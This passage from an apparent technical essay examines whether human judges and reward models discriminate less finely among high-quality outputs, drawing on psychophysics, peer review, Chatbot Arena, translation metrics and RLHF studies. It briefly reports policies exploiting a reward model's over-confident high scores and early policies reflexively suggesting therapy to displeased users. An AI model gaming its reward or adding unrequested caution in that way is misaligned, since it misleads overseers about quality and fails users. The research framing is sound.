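| 90 to 99 | 10 to 1 | 1.1 | 26.5 |

Both columns of rewards use the same outputs, quality scale and Weber fraction, but the reward is flattest among the good outputs in one column and steepest among them in the other. Weber's law alone therefore does not determine which end of the quality scale has the flatter rewards.

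The bottom row also shows the formula breaking down. Removing the last error would add an infinite reward, which would require every judge, every time, to prefer a flawless output to one with a single slip. Real judges overlook slips. Fechner's correction, which adds a constant to the magnitude, deals with this. With a constant of 5 the reward becomes −11.5 ln(e + 5), and removing the last error adds 2.1, for a vote of 89 to 11. Going from 20 errors to 10 adds 5.9, against 1.3 for going from 90 to 80, so the top is still the steepest part. The more often judges miss errors, the larger the constant has to be, and with a very large one the reward is close to a straight line. (The logarithm of merits fails near zero as well. It assigns an infinitely low score to an output with no merits, though nothing in a bad email is infinitely bad.)

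A few experiments have varied the number of errors while holding the content fixed. For *Grammar matters*, Bleske-Rechek, Paulich and colleagues (2019) sent a job applicant's cover letter to adults in the American Midwest and received 201 replies. Each person read one of three versions, with zero, two or four grammatical errors per hundred words. The average rating of the writing on a seven-point scale was 5.79 with no errors, 3.61 with two per hundred words and 2.95 with four. The first two errors per hundred words lowered the average rating more than three times as much as the next two, as one would expect if readers respond to errors and the curve is steepest near perfection. Another explanation is that readers judged the letter either careful or careless and took little notice of how careless it was, which would produce the same pattern without Weber's law.

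*Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* (2022) tested whether readers simply sort writers into careful and careless. In the experiment, 100 people rated the trustworthiness of short forum posts about multiple sclerosis on a slider from 0 to 100. Two misspellings lowered a post's rating by 5.9 points and five lowered it by 13.5, or 3.0 and 2.7 points per error. This nearly linear penalty counts against both a simple careful-or-careless judgment and strong compression. But the 95% interval for the two-error penalty runs from 2.6 to 9.2 points, so the relationship could still curve moderately in either direction. The paper also cites a study of professional recruiters in which ten misspellings in an application did no more damage than five, which means that added errors mattered more in applications that had few.

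Engineers who study streaming video have found the same shape. *On Additive and Multiplicative QoS-QoE Models for Multiple QoS Parameters* (Hoßfeld, Skorin-Kapov and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothesis that viewers' sensitivity to a fault is proportional to the quality they are currently getting. This implies an exponential curve, and viewers' ratings do fall roughly exponentially with the number of times a video stalls, so the first stall lowers them the most. For the wait before a video starts, the paper uses a logarithm with an added constant, which is also steepest at zero. The worry about reward models is based on a logarithm too, but in this case the logarithm makes viewers most sensitive when quality is highest.

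These are ratings of single items, while votes between items also depend on how much the impression of each item varies. A large drop in average rating between a clean letter and a flawed one therefore does not guarantee that judges would tell them apart more reliably when comparing them. Typos and stalls are also unusually easy to notice.

Merits matter more when the outputs contain no errors. Neither of the two courteous answers to the student contains a mistake, so a judge has to decide which has slightly more of the same merit. Many comparisons involve both merits and errors, as with the two summaries of the bride's post. If specimens of writing differ in how ambiguous they are, as Thurstone suspected, there may be no single curve relating votes to quality for prose. The evidence on errors supports a narrower conclusion. When good outputs still differ in visible defects, there is no reason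 to expect judges to become worse at telling them apart as quality rises, and some reason to expect them to become better.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

Defects among good outputs are often not visible. A fluent answer may rest on a false premise, and a program may fail only on rare inputs. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models votes on the assumption that judges have limited time and attention. The log-odds that a judge prefers one output to another are

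ℓ = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in reward that the judge would see after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β determines how much of that difference affects the vote, with none doing so at β = 0. The default η covers other influences, such as which answer came first or which has neater formatting. β depends on the judge and the pair of outputs, unlike the β of the KL penalty, which developers set during training.

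The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which each bit of information has a cost and people stop taking in information when more isn't worth that cost. In the theory's optimal solution, β is one divided by the cost per bit. Xing uses the formula as a simplified description of votes in general and doesn't claim that the theory strictly implies it.

A pair can be hard to judge because the outputs are close in value or because the difference is hard to notice. With no default, a true difference of 0.2 at full attention (β = 1) and a true difference of 2 at β = 0.1 both give log-odds of 0.2. Judges split 55 to 45 in both cases, so the reward model learns the same small gap, even though the true difference is ten times larger in the second. Weber's law fits this form too. If the true value of an output is its quality q, the steps from 10 to 20 and from 80 to 90 have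 the same true difference Δ, but β is 0.80 for the low pair and 0.14 for the high one.

More votes cannot separate the two explanations, because any rewards for the outputs and any attention multipliers for the pairs reproduce every vote share exactly if each default is set to η = ℓ − βΔ. Ruling out defaults helps only a little, since any rewards that agree with each pair's majority still fit if β is set to ℓ/Δ. The votes then show which output in a compared pair is better but not by how much, and a claim about flattening depends on how much. Testing that claim therefore requires an independent quality scale to restrict the possibilities.

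When attention is low, it takes many votes to learn even the direction of a preference. Suppose that defaults are zero and β is known, and a developer wants to know which of two outputs is better with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's lower bound is about 81 votes if βΔ is 0.2. If attention falls to a tenth, the bound rises a hundredfold, to about 8,100. At zero attention, votes still come in, but they split evenly, so no number of them is enough.

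Response times can add information about the size of a difference that votes barely provide. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference. One choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the signed difference but only 0.0001 bits about its size, because a vote for the left bar is the same whether that bar was slightly closer or much closer. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. Their sensitivity also varied. The log-odds of choosing the closer bar rose by 0.45 per step of true difference for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive, which gives JNDs of 2.4 and 0.4 steps. One unit of a score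 fitted to the first person's votes would therefore represent a much larger true difference than one unit fitted to the second's. It is unknown how well response times would work for judging essays, since comparing bars takes only seconds and has a right answer.

Attention that varies from pair to pair can also make the ranking wrong. Xing gives an example with three outputs, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. At one of the scales for which the result holds, 60% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, so the majority is right on every pair. This could happen if C is B with an obvious blunder added, while A is written differently and its advantages take some checking. If the training data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. These scores rank B above A, although A has the higher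 true reward and most judges preferred it to B.

This happens because the gaps between single scores have to add up. Log-odds of 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C require 2.4 for A over C, or 92% of the vote, but the judges gave A only 60%. The fitted scores are a compromise, and B's large win over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. Removing the comparisons between B and C would put A back on top, even though the majority in those comparisons was correct. The reward therefore depends on which outputs developers choose to compare. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is a general feature of reward models and a reason to train a model on pairs instead.

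Xing measured how far log-odds around a loop fail to add up in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. The data held 57,477 contests between 64 models. After Xing excluded ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes remained. Xing divided the variation in log-odds into a part that single scores can represent and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic part was 4.2% of the total. Chance alone produces some cyclic variation, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations, and the probability of a share at least as large as the real one was 0.008.

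The effect is small and somewhat fragile. Using the best single scores instead of the observed rates loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison, once sampling noise is removed. The result held with a minimum of 50 or 200 votes per pair, but p rose to 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side. The excess was largest for coding prompts, which might be because code takes more attention to judge. However, there was no excess for mathematics, which is hardly easier to judge. The samples for individual subjects were too small to support a conclusion.

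Limited attention is also only one possible cause of the cycles. The votes combine many people and many prompts, and as Munos and colleagues note, a group can have cyclic preferences even when each member's are consistent. The platform's choice of which models to pair may also have contributed. The test is not evidence for or against Weber's law either. If judges' votes followed r = 11.5 ln q exactly, the gaps would sum to zero around every loop and the cyclic share would be zero, however flat the reward was at the top.

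## How well people tell good outputs apart

In several studies, human judges agree less as the outputs get better, which seems to support the first premise, that people discriminate less finely among good outputs than among poor ones. But judges also agree less when outputs are closer in quality, and good outputs often are closer because they lack the blunders that make some poor outputs much worse than others. Weber's law is a stronger claim, that a difference of a fixed size is harder to notice when both outputs are better. Testing it requires holding the difference constant while changing the level of quality, which hardly anyone has done.

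### Where agreement falls

Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, collected answers from 31 language models to 90 questions about Korean history, food, language and society. Fifteen native speakers scored the answers from 1 to 5, two to each answer, using a rubric and a reference answer worth 5. The two scores were the same 52.2% of the time and one point apart 30.7% of the time. Agreement was highest for answers scored 1 and fell as scores rose. The researchers conclude that people commonly agree on which answers are poor but often differ over which are excellent.

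Premise 1 predicts this pattern, but a score of 1 is also easy to agree on. When Son and colleagues examined 15% of the answers, about 375, they found 149 with text in other languages and 105 that refused the question or were otherwise incomplete. Raters don't need fine discrimination to mark such answers down. Chance agreement is also higher for scores that raters use more often. If raters gave 40% of answers a 1 and 10% a 5, two people scoring at random in those proportions would match on 40% of the first person's 1s and only 10% of the 5s. The published rates don't correct for this.

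In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues asked five experts, four of them with doctorates, to compare long reports that six AI systems had written on computer-science questions. An expert read three reports on the same question, which took 45 to 50 minutes, and ranked them, with ties allowed. Two experts ranked each of 200 such sets, and they agreed on 55.0% of the resulting 600 pairs of reports. Agreement was 73.1% when the pair came from the best and worst systems, and 55.3% when it came from the two best.

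Part of the low agreement comes from how Hwang and colleagues counted ties. They recorded a disagreement whenever one expert called a tie and the other had a preference, and relaxing that rule raised the overall agreement rate from 55.0% to 82.9%. Their comparison shows that experts agree less about systems that are close in quality. They don't give the agreement rate for two poor systems that are equally close, so the comparison can't show whether high quality itself makes reports harder to judge.

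### Range restriction

When the items compared differ little, correlation and agreement fall even if the judges are just as precise, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Suppose a judge's impression of any output, good or bad, has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the standard deviation of quality is 20 points across all outputs but only 5 among the good ones.

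| | All outputs | Good outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of quality | 20 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of a judge's error | 10 | 10 |
| Correlation between two judges' ratings | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Two judges pick the same output from a random pair | 80% | 56% |
| A judge picks the better output from a random pair | 85% | 65% |
| A judge picks the better of two outputs 10 points apart | 76% | 76% |

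The correlation is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error, so it falls from 400/500 to 25/125. The last row shows that the JND is about 9.5 points at every level, so a difference of 10 points is as easy to notice among good outputs as anywhere else. Under Weber's law, the JND would grow with quality. Anyone who saw only the middle rows would wrongly conclude that the judges had become much worse.

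Something similar happened when researchers moved from older AI stories to newer ones. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories by leading models. Two readers agreed on which story they preferred overall 51.9% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Averaging five readers' judgments gave a reliability of about 0.27. An earlier study of stories by Reddit users and weaker models reported 0.60. If both figures refer to five readers, the reliability of a single reader fell from 0.23 to 0.07. Halving the spread in story quality would be enough to produce that drop, assuming readers' errors stayed the same size.

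Range restriction brings votes closer to 50–50 because the outputs being compared differ little in quality, and a reward model trained on those votes will score good outputs close together. This is not compression, because a given difference in quality still changes the score by as much as it would among worse outputs.

Peer review is an example of judging quality on a rough scale. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the conference, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they split on 43. A paper accepted by one committee therefore had about a 50% chance of being accepted by the other. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees split on 23.0% of papers, according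 to *The Review Lottery* (2026). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) estimates that a second committee would again have changed about half the list of accepted papers.

A paper that the first committee accepted had a 50% chance of acceptance by the second, and a paper that the first rejected had an 82% chance of rejection. The second committee accepted 27% of all papers and rejected 73%, so chance alone would have produced rates of 27% and 73%. Both observed rates are about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. People often cite the 50% figure as a sign that reviewers can't recognize good papers, but it is lower because the committees accepted few papers. The decisions don't show that good papers were harder to judge than bad ones.

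Citations provide better evidence. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with the logarithm of each paper's citation count. The correlation was 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace and 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, among the 414 accepted papers. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

Range restriction accounts for some of this. If scores follow a bell curve and the conference takes the top quarter, scores vary about two-thirds as much among accepted papers as among rejected ones. A correlation of 0.22 would then shrink to about 0.15. The further drop to 0.05 is a little under two standard errors, so it could be chance or a modest loss of discrimination at the top. It could also be because accepted papers all appeared at the same conference, while rejected ones went to outlets of varying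 prominence. If the better rejected papers found better outlets, that would have raised the correlation among them. Reviewers also noticed something about the accepted papers that wasn't reflected in their quality scores. Their stated confidence in their own reviews correlated at 0.25 with citations, perhaps because clear papers are easier to review and more likely to be cited.

### What ties mean

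Voters in Chatbot Arena can call a tie or say that both answers are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that 18.7% of votes are ties and 17.0% are "both are bad". If people could tell poor answers apart much more easily than good ones, we might expect ties to be far more common than "both are bad". The two rates are about equal, but this is only weak evidence against such a difference, because a voter who clicks "both are bad" may still have a favorite, and nobody knows how many of the pairs were good. Voters' standards also change. The share of "both are bad" votes rose over time, and the paper attributes to voters any part of the rise that it can't explain by changes in prompts, models or the site's design.

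*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that ties in Arena data cluster among closely matched models. But Lee sorted the pairs by how closely matched the models were, not by how strong they were, so two weak models might tie as often as two strong ones. An even result can also mean there were too few votes. Detecting a preference with 90% power takes about 2.63/δ² votes, where δ is the distance from an even split. A 75% preference therefore takes 42 votes, and a 55% preference takes about 1,050. Of the model pairs with at least 200 votes, 17.6% were within ten percentage points of even.

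Similar outputs are sometimes easier to tell apart than their scores suggest. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. Versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. (The second figure probably includes both ties and "both are bad" votes, since their rates, 18.7% and 17.0%, add up to nearly the same.) When voters did choose between versions of the same model, they favored one more strongly than Bradley–Terry scores predicted, with log-odds 1.37 times as large. For models of different sizes from the same generation, the factor was 1.26. For example, the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

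Thurstone's full formula can explain this because it includes the correlation between a judge's two impressions, which he thought it safe to ignore for complicated things. If two answers share much of their wording and layout, whatever a judge happens to like or dislike about these affects both impressions equally and cancels out. A correlation of ρ makes the votes as decisive as if the gap were 1/√(1 − ρ) times as large, so a factor of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. Xing's model of limited attention predicts the opposite, that votes are less decisive when two answers are hard to tell apart.

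If the same holds for single answers, judges may be fairly good at choosing between two answers from one well-trained policy, which tend to be similar. Bakshi and colleagues call this a hypothesis because Arena scores apply to whole models. The result for versions of a model also depends on how ties are treated, and the factor drops to about 1.2 when all ties are included.

### Crowds, experts and the top of the scale

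Judges sometimes miss considerable differences between good outputs. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) studied how people evaluate news translations from English into German and from Chinese into English. For each language pair, they used ten sets of translations, some by professional translators and the rest mostly by leading machine systems. Crowd workers and six professional translators rated every passage from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). Another six professionals marked individual errors, with a penalty of 5 for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones.

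In English–German, the crowd's averages for the ten sets ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, a range four times as wide. Careless ratings of individual passages are unlikely to explain the crowd's narrower range, because random errors largely cancel in an average over 1,418 passages. In Chinese–English, the crowd rated a machine system above both human translations, while the professionals rated both human translations above every machine system. The human translations also had the lowest error penalties, at 3.43 and 3.62 per passage, compared with 5.03 for the best machine system.

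In this case, the poor discrimination came from the choice of judges. The professionals used the same scale as the crowd, but they saw errors that the crowd missed and spread their ratings out. The crowd's ratings look like a ceiling effect, which occurs when items bunch near the top of a scale and leave no room to mark one as better, but the professionals' ratings show that the scale had room. A reward model trained on the crowd's ratings would have given nearly the same score to translations whose error penalties differed fourfold.

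The top of a rating scale can still limit reward models trained on ratings. In HelpSteer2, a public set of about 12,000 pairs of answers, annotators scored each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 5. An annotator who gives two answers a 5 has no way to record that one is better. Direct comparisons avoid this because a judge can always prefer one of two excellent answers.

Even native speakers who are checking facts can miss an error in a good answer. Son and colleagues planted false information in 88 answers with average scores above 4, then asked three reviewers whether the altered passages were true. The reviewers missed the error in 34 of them. This shows that people often miss differences among good answers, but not that they miss them more often than among poor answers, because the researchers didn't plant similar errors in poor answers.

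### Differences of taste

Judges can also disagree because they want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a second set of about 10,000 pairs. They found that annotators disagreed over which answer was better in 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs and 39% of MultiPref's, excluding cases where the preferences were only slight. After examining samples by hand, they judged that more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Length played a part in 44% of the HelpSteer2 disagreements and 38% of those in MultiPref, while errors played a part in 24% and 14%. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers differ obviously in length, at 356 and 53 words.

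The students who compared stories also seem to have differed in taste. One preferred the newer "reasoning" model's story in 80% of pairs, and another in only 36.7%. For six of the seven, overall preference closely followed at least one specific quality, such as how engaging the story was, which wouldn't happen if they were guessing. All seven chose the same story in three of the 60 pairs, so they could agree when one was clearly better.

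Taste probably matters more as outputs improve. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a blunder to one with a blunder, whatever length or style they like. But if neither answer has one, much of the difference between them is length and style, and people's tastes in those vary. Votes between the best outputs would then move towards 50–50 even if every judge could see every difference perfectly.

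Retesting the same people helps separate taste from noise, because judges who disagree only in taste should each make the same choice again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons in total after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Their judgments were quite noisy, even though the answers were replies to their own past queries. They chose the same side in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called one answer "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%).

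With so few comparisons, the 15-point difference between those two rates has a margin of error of about 22 points. The study also sorted the comparisons by how strong the preference was, not how good the answers were, so it can't show whether people are less consistent about good answers.

### The same difference at different levels

Engineers who work on image and video compression can test Weber's law directly because they control the amount of compression. They can show viewers two versions of a picture that differ by a fixed amount, first with both versions close to the original and then with both badly degraded. When both versions are very close to the original, viewers can't see the distortion and can only guess. The formula for errors needed a constant because of this same limit. A reward trained on such comparisons would be flat from the original down to the first visible distortion.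 It would be flat there because viewers can't see distortion below a threshold, which does not imply that the just-noticeable difference keeps growing as quality rises.

There seems to be no published JND study of text quality. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) applied user-experience methods to translations and summaries, but it collected ratings on pairs of opposite adjectives rather than measuring thresholds. An experiment in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, comes closer to a detection test. Two groups of about 80 people each tried to tell machine-written news articles from human ones. They were right 88% of the time when the machine was a deliberately bad model and 52% when it was GPT-3. But the bad model's articles also differed more from human writing, so the size of the difference and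 the level of quality changed together.

The averages in Freitag and colleagues' study allow a rough test, because one group of professionals counted errors and a different group gave overall ratings. In English–German, the error penalty rises from 0.75 for the best human translation to 1.41 for the third-best, while the rating falls from 5.16 to 4.32, or 1.3 rating points per point of penalty. From the third-best human translation to the weakest machine system, the penalty rises to 2.99 and the rating falls to 3.32, or only 0.6 rating points per point of penalty.

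The professionals' ratings therefore fell fastest among the best translations, the opposite of what premise 1 requires. The third human translation was a deliberate paraphrase, which may have affected its rating. Without it, the rating falls by 0.95 per point between the best human and the best machine translation, and by 0.65 among the machine translations. In Chinese–English the corresponding figures are 0.19 and 0.17, so the decline is nearly linear. These figures are averages over whole sets of translations, so they show how far ratings fall but not how reliably a judge would choose between two translations.

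The number of ratings needed to rank translation systems hints at how reliable the ratings are. Freitag and colleagues estimated that closely recovering the ranking of the ten sets takes 951 error-marked passages per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. The gap between the best and worst sets was similar, at 2.2 and 2.4 penalty points respectively, but the Chinese–English translations had many more errors. The professionals needed about four times as many passages where quality was lower. Weber's law predicts something like this if judges respond to errors, though the languages differ in other ways and the Chinese–English machine systems had slightly closer scores.

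The evidence above concerns errors, but premise 1 is most plausible for merits. A direct test would need texts without mistakes. Researchers could write essays that differ only in the number of sound supporting examples, then ask judges to choose between essays with three and four examples and between essays with eight and nine. If the share of judges preferring the essay with more examples fell from 75% to 60%, the extra example would have become either harder to notice or less valuable to the reader. Asking the judges which essay had more examples would distinguish between these explanations.

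## How reward models score good outputs, and why

Training pushes a policy towards outputs that its reward model scores highly, so the argument about flattening needs evidence about reward models as well as judges. Plenty of evidence shows that reward models are less accurate when they compare good outputs with each other. The cause is harder to establish, because at least five explanations predict such a drop, and only one involves the limits of human discrimination.

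### The first clear report

The first clear report came from Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful one. In separate conversations, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. The researchers then trained reward models, which they call preference models, on these choices.

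They checked calibration by grouping held-out pairs by the gap between the two scores and plotting how often the crowdworker had chosen the higher-scoring reply. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts 73% at a gap of 1 and 88% at a gap of 2. Reward models trained only on helpfulness matched the predicted curve very closely. Those trained on both kinds of conversation were slightly under-confident, meaning that crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring reply a little more often than the gap implied. This is good evidence for premise 2, that a reward model reproduces the discriminability in its labels.

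Bai and colleagues later write that reward models become less calibrated and less robust as scores rise, and they cite this plot for the loss of calibration. But the plot sorts pairs by the gap between their scores, not by how high the scores are, so two poor replies and two excellent ones appear at the same point if their gaps are equal. Another of their plots includes only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, and accuracy falls as the threshold rises. This can happen without any loss of calibration, because discarding every pair with a low-scoring reply mostly leaves small gaps, where even a perfectly calibrated model is less accurate. Such a model is right 88% of the time on pairs with a gap of 2 and 62% of the time on pairs with a gap of 0.5.

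The researchers suggested three causes for the drop. Telling sophisticated replies apart may take more ability, the training data contain few such replies, and two high-scoring replies already have similar scores. The last is the same range restriction that lowers agreement between human judges.

Their evidence on robustness is firmer. They split the comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained a policy against the first model while scoring its replies with the second. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's scores pulled ahead, so some of the reward the policy gained did not show up in the scores of an equally good reward model. Larger reward models were more robust. The researchers note that the two models may share some mistakes, which this test would miss.

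In that experiment the reward rose too fast at high scores, whereas premise 3 predicts that it rises too slowly. Crowdworkers' comparisons showed a similar problem, since they preferred the trained policies to the starting model, but not by the margins the reward models predicted. This over-confidence is not evidence of compression, though both faults can occur together, because a reward may rise too slowly with real improvements and too fast with features that merely resemble them.

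### Filling in the top of the range

Bai and colleagues believed the trouble at high scores came from a lack of data there. To get more, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its replies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. They repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks and called it iterated online training. The base data had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. Another 52,000 involved replies that an early reward model had selected, usually as the best of 16, and 22,000 more involved replies from the online policies.

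The new policies did better, but they had also benefited from more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore compared two datasets of the same size. One held only the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other held about 15,000 from each of the three sources. They trained a reward model and then a policy on each, with the same settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so better examples helped even without a larger dataset. That policy earned higher scores on Elo, the rating system used in chess. A gap of one point in reward corresponds to 174 Elo points.

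But the final reward model, which trained on all three sources, still did worse on better replies. Its accuracy was 74% on base comparisons, 70% on those with selected replies and 67% on those from online policies. If every pair within a source were equally hard, those rates would correspond to score gaps of 1.05, 0.85 and 0.71, a fall of about a third. The online comparisons were the scarcest, which may explain some of the fall. The online replies may also have been more alike, or harder for crowdworkers to judge.

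The way the researchers filtered the data makes inherited flattening harder to see. The interface recorded how strongly crowdworkers preferred a reply, and the researchers dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference. If near-ties are more common among good replies, dropping them made the remaining votes look more decisive than people's preferences were, and made the reward steeper at the top.

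The conversations about harm show what happens when training data mostly lacks the top of the range. Crowdworkers always picked the more harmful reply, so each conversation moved towards worse ones. The reward model learned what to avoid, but the data contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to change the person's mind. In an early phase of the project, many policies suggested therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers had not asked crowdworkers to tell thoughtful replies from stock ones, though most people could probably do so.

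Reward models for robots can have the opposite problem, misjudging bad behavior rather than good. *Position* (2026) reports that three leading models gave rising rewards throughout videos in which the robot failed, and argues that such models need more examples of bad behavior. If reward models are unreliable wherever examples are scarce, they can misjudge either very good or very bad outputs, and the cause need not have anything to do with how people perceive magnitudes.

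### Learned translation metrics

Studies of translation have a quality scale that is independent of people's preferences, which studies of chatbots rarely have. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, tested automatic metrics against errors marked by experts, who deduct 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Many of these metrics closely resemble reward models. COMET, for instance, is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, and developers use such metrics to choose among translations and to train translation systems.

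The researchers tested how well each metric ranked different English-to-German translations of the same source text. They then repeated the test using only high-quality translations, defined as those without a major error. Correlations with the experts' scores fell for every metric.

| Metric | Correlation, all translations | Correlation, high-quality only | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.461 | 0.202 | 44% |
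| CometKiwi | 0.411 | 0.182 | 44% |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.427 | 0.223 | 52% |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.456 | 0.327 | 72% |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.462 | 0.368 | 80% |

Agrawal and colleagues caution that human ratings of high-quality translations all lie between −5 and 0 and often tie. This narrow range accounts for some of the drop in correlation, and most metrics seldom give equal scores to equally good translations.

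The narrow range cannot be the whole explanation. COMET and GEMBA-MQM were compared with the same expert marks on the same translations, and they started with almost the same correlation, but COMET lost more than half of its correlation and GEMBA-MQM lost a fifth. If range restriction were the only cause, and each metric's errors were the same size at every level of quality, the two should have fallen to about the same figure. GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4, a large language model, to list errors. That makes it better at recognizing ties, which probably accounts for part of its advantage.

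Larger versions of CometKiwi keep more of their correlation on good outputs. The smallest version keeps 44%, XL keeps 52% and XXL keeps 72%. The versions may differ in more than size, but the pattern suggests that some of the lost correlation also comes from limits on what the model can detect.

Nine of the 15 metrics also failed to give at least 0.99, on a scale where 1 is perfect, to translations in which the experts found no errors. The researchers suggest that metrics trained on 0-to-100 ratings do badly here because such ratings agree poorly with the errors that experts mark. GEMBA-MQM did best at identifying error-free translations, but it often gave perfect marks to GPT-4's own translations when experts had found errors in them.

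### What good average calibration can hide

Newer reward models often look well calibrated. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which researchers calculate by grouping predictions of similar confidence, finding the difference in each group between the average prediction and the observed rate, and averaging those differences with more weight on larger groups. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) calculated it in *Calibrated Preference Learning* for models on RewardBench 2, a test in which a reward model scores four responses to each prompt. They turned the scores into probabilities that each response was best, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options.

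Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. This correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, perhaps because one small mistake there can make a whole answer wrong. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) describes how some reward models give unequal scores to equally good answers. The test does not cover this problem because it left out the benchmark's "Ties" category, which does not fit a format with a single winner.

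Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model on what users wrote to a chatbot after reading its answers. Its calibration error was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older model trained on preference pairs. The researchers calculated these figures after rescaling the score gaps with one multiplier and one offset, which they fitted on half of the test data. Rescaling applies the same multiplier to every pair, so it can correct a reward that is too flat everywhere but not one that is too flat only at the top.

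Both calibration errors are averages over all levels of quality, so errors at different levels can cancel. Thies and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on many days. If it rains on 20% of those days in one season and 40% in another, the forecasts look perfect overall but are wrong in both seasons.

The same thing can happen with a reward model. Suppose it predicts a 70% preference for each of 1,000 pairs, which is a score gap of 0.85. The favored output wins 72% of the time in 900 ordinary pairs and 52% of the time in 100 pairs of excellent outputs. That makes 700 wins, as predicted, so the calibration error is zero. But a 52% win rate corresponds to a gap of only 0.08, so the reward is about ten times too steep on the excellent pairs. If the favored output instead won 68% of the ordinary pairs and 88% of the excellent ones, it would still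 win 700 times, but the gap on excellent pairs should be 2.0 and the reward there would be far too flat.

Best-of-n exposes errors of this kind because it selects from the top of the range. When a developer picks the best of 64 outputs, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined top-scoring answers directly, using 13 reward models and five tasks with checkable answers. In 59 of the 65 pairs of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers to a prompt was correct more often than the average answer. The six exceptions all occurred on one set of programming problems.

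Current reward models therefore don't generally fail at the top of their range. Gui and colleagues tested how well different measures predict where choosing from fewer outputs would give better results, rating each measure on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their measure of the top eighth got 0.983 and ordinary ranking accuracy got 0.972, a difference that could be chance, so predicting these cases didn't require a special test. The spread of the top scores got 0.355, with an interval that included 0.5, so a small spread is a poor warning sign by itself. These tasks mark every answer as right or wrong, so they can test whether high scores go to correct answers, but not whether a reward model can tell a good answer from an excellent one.

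Choosing test cases on which reward models disagree reveals other differences. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, had ten reward models score five responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For every two reward models, they picked the ten pairs of responses on which the two models' score gaps differed most, then asked Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, which response was better. The reward models agreed with its choices between 24.9% and 91.6% of the time. The resulting ranking differed considerably from the one on RewardBench 2, where the last-placed model had done much better.

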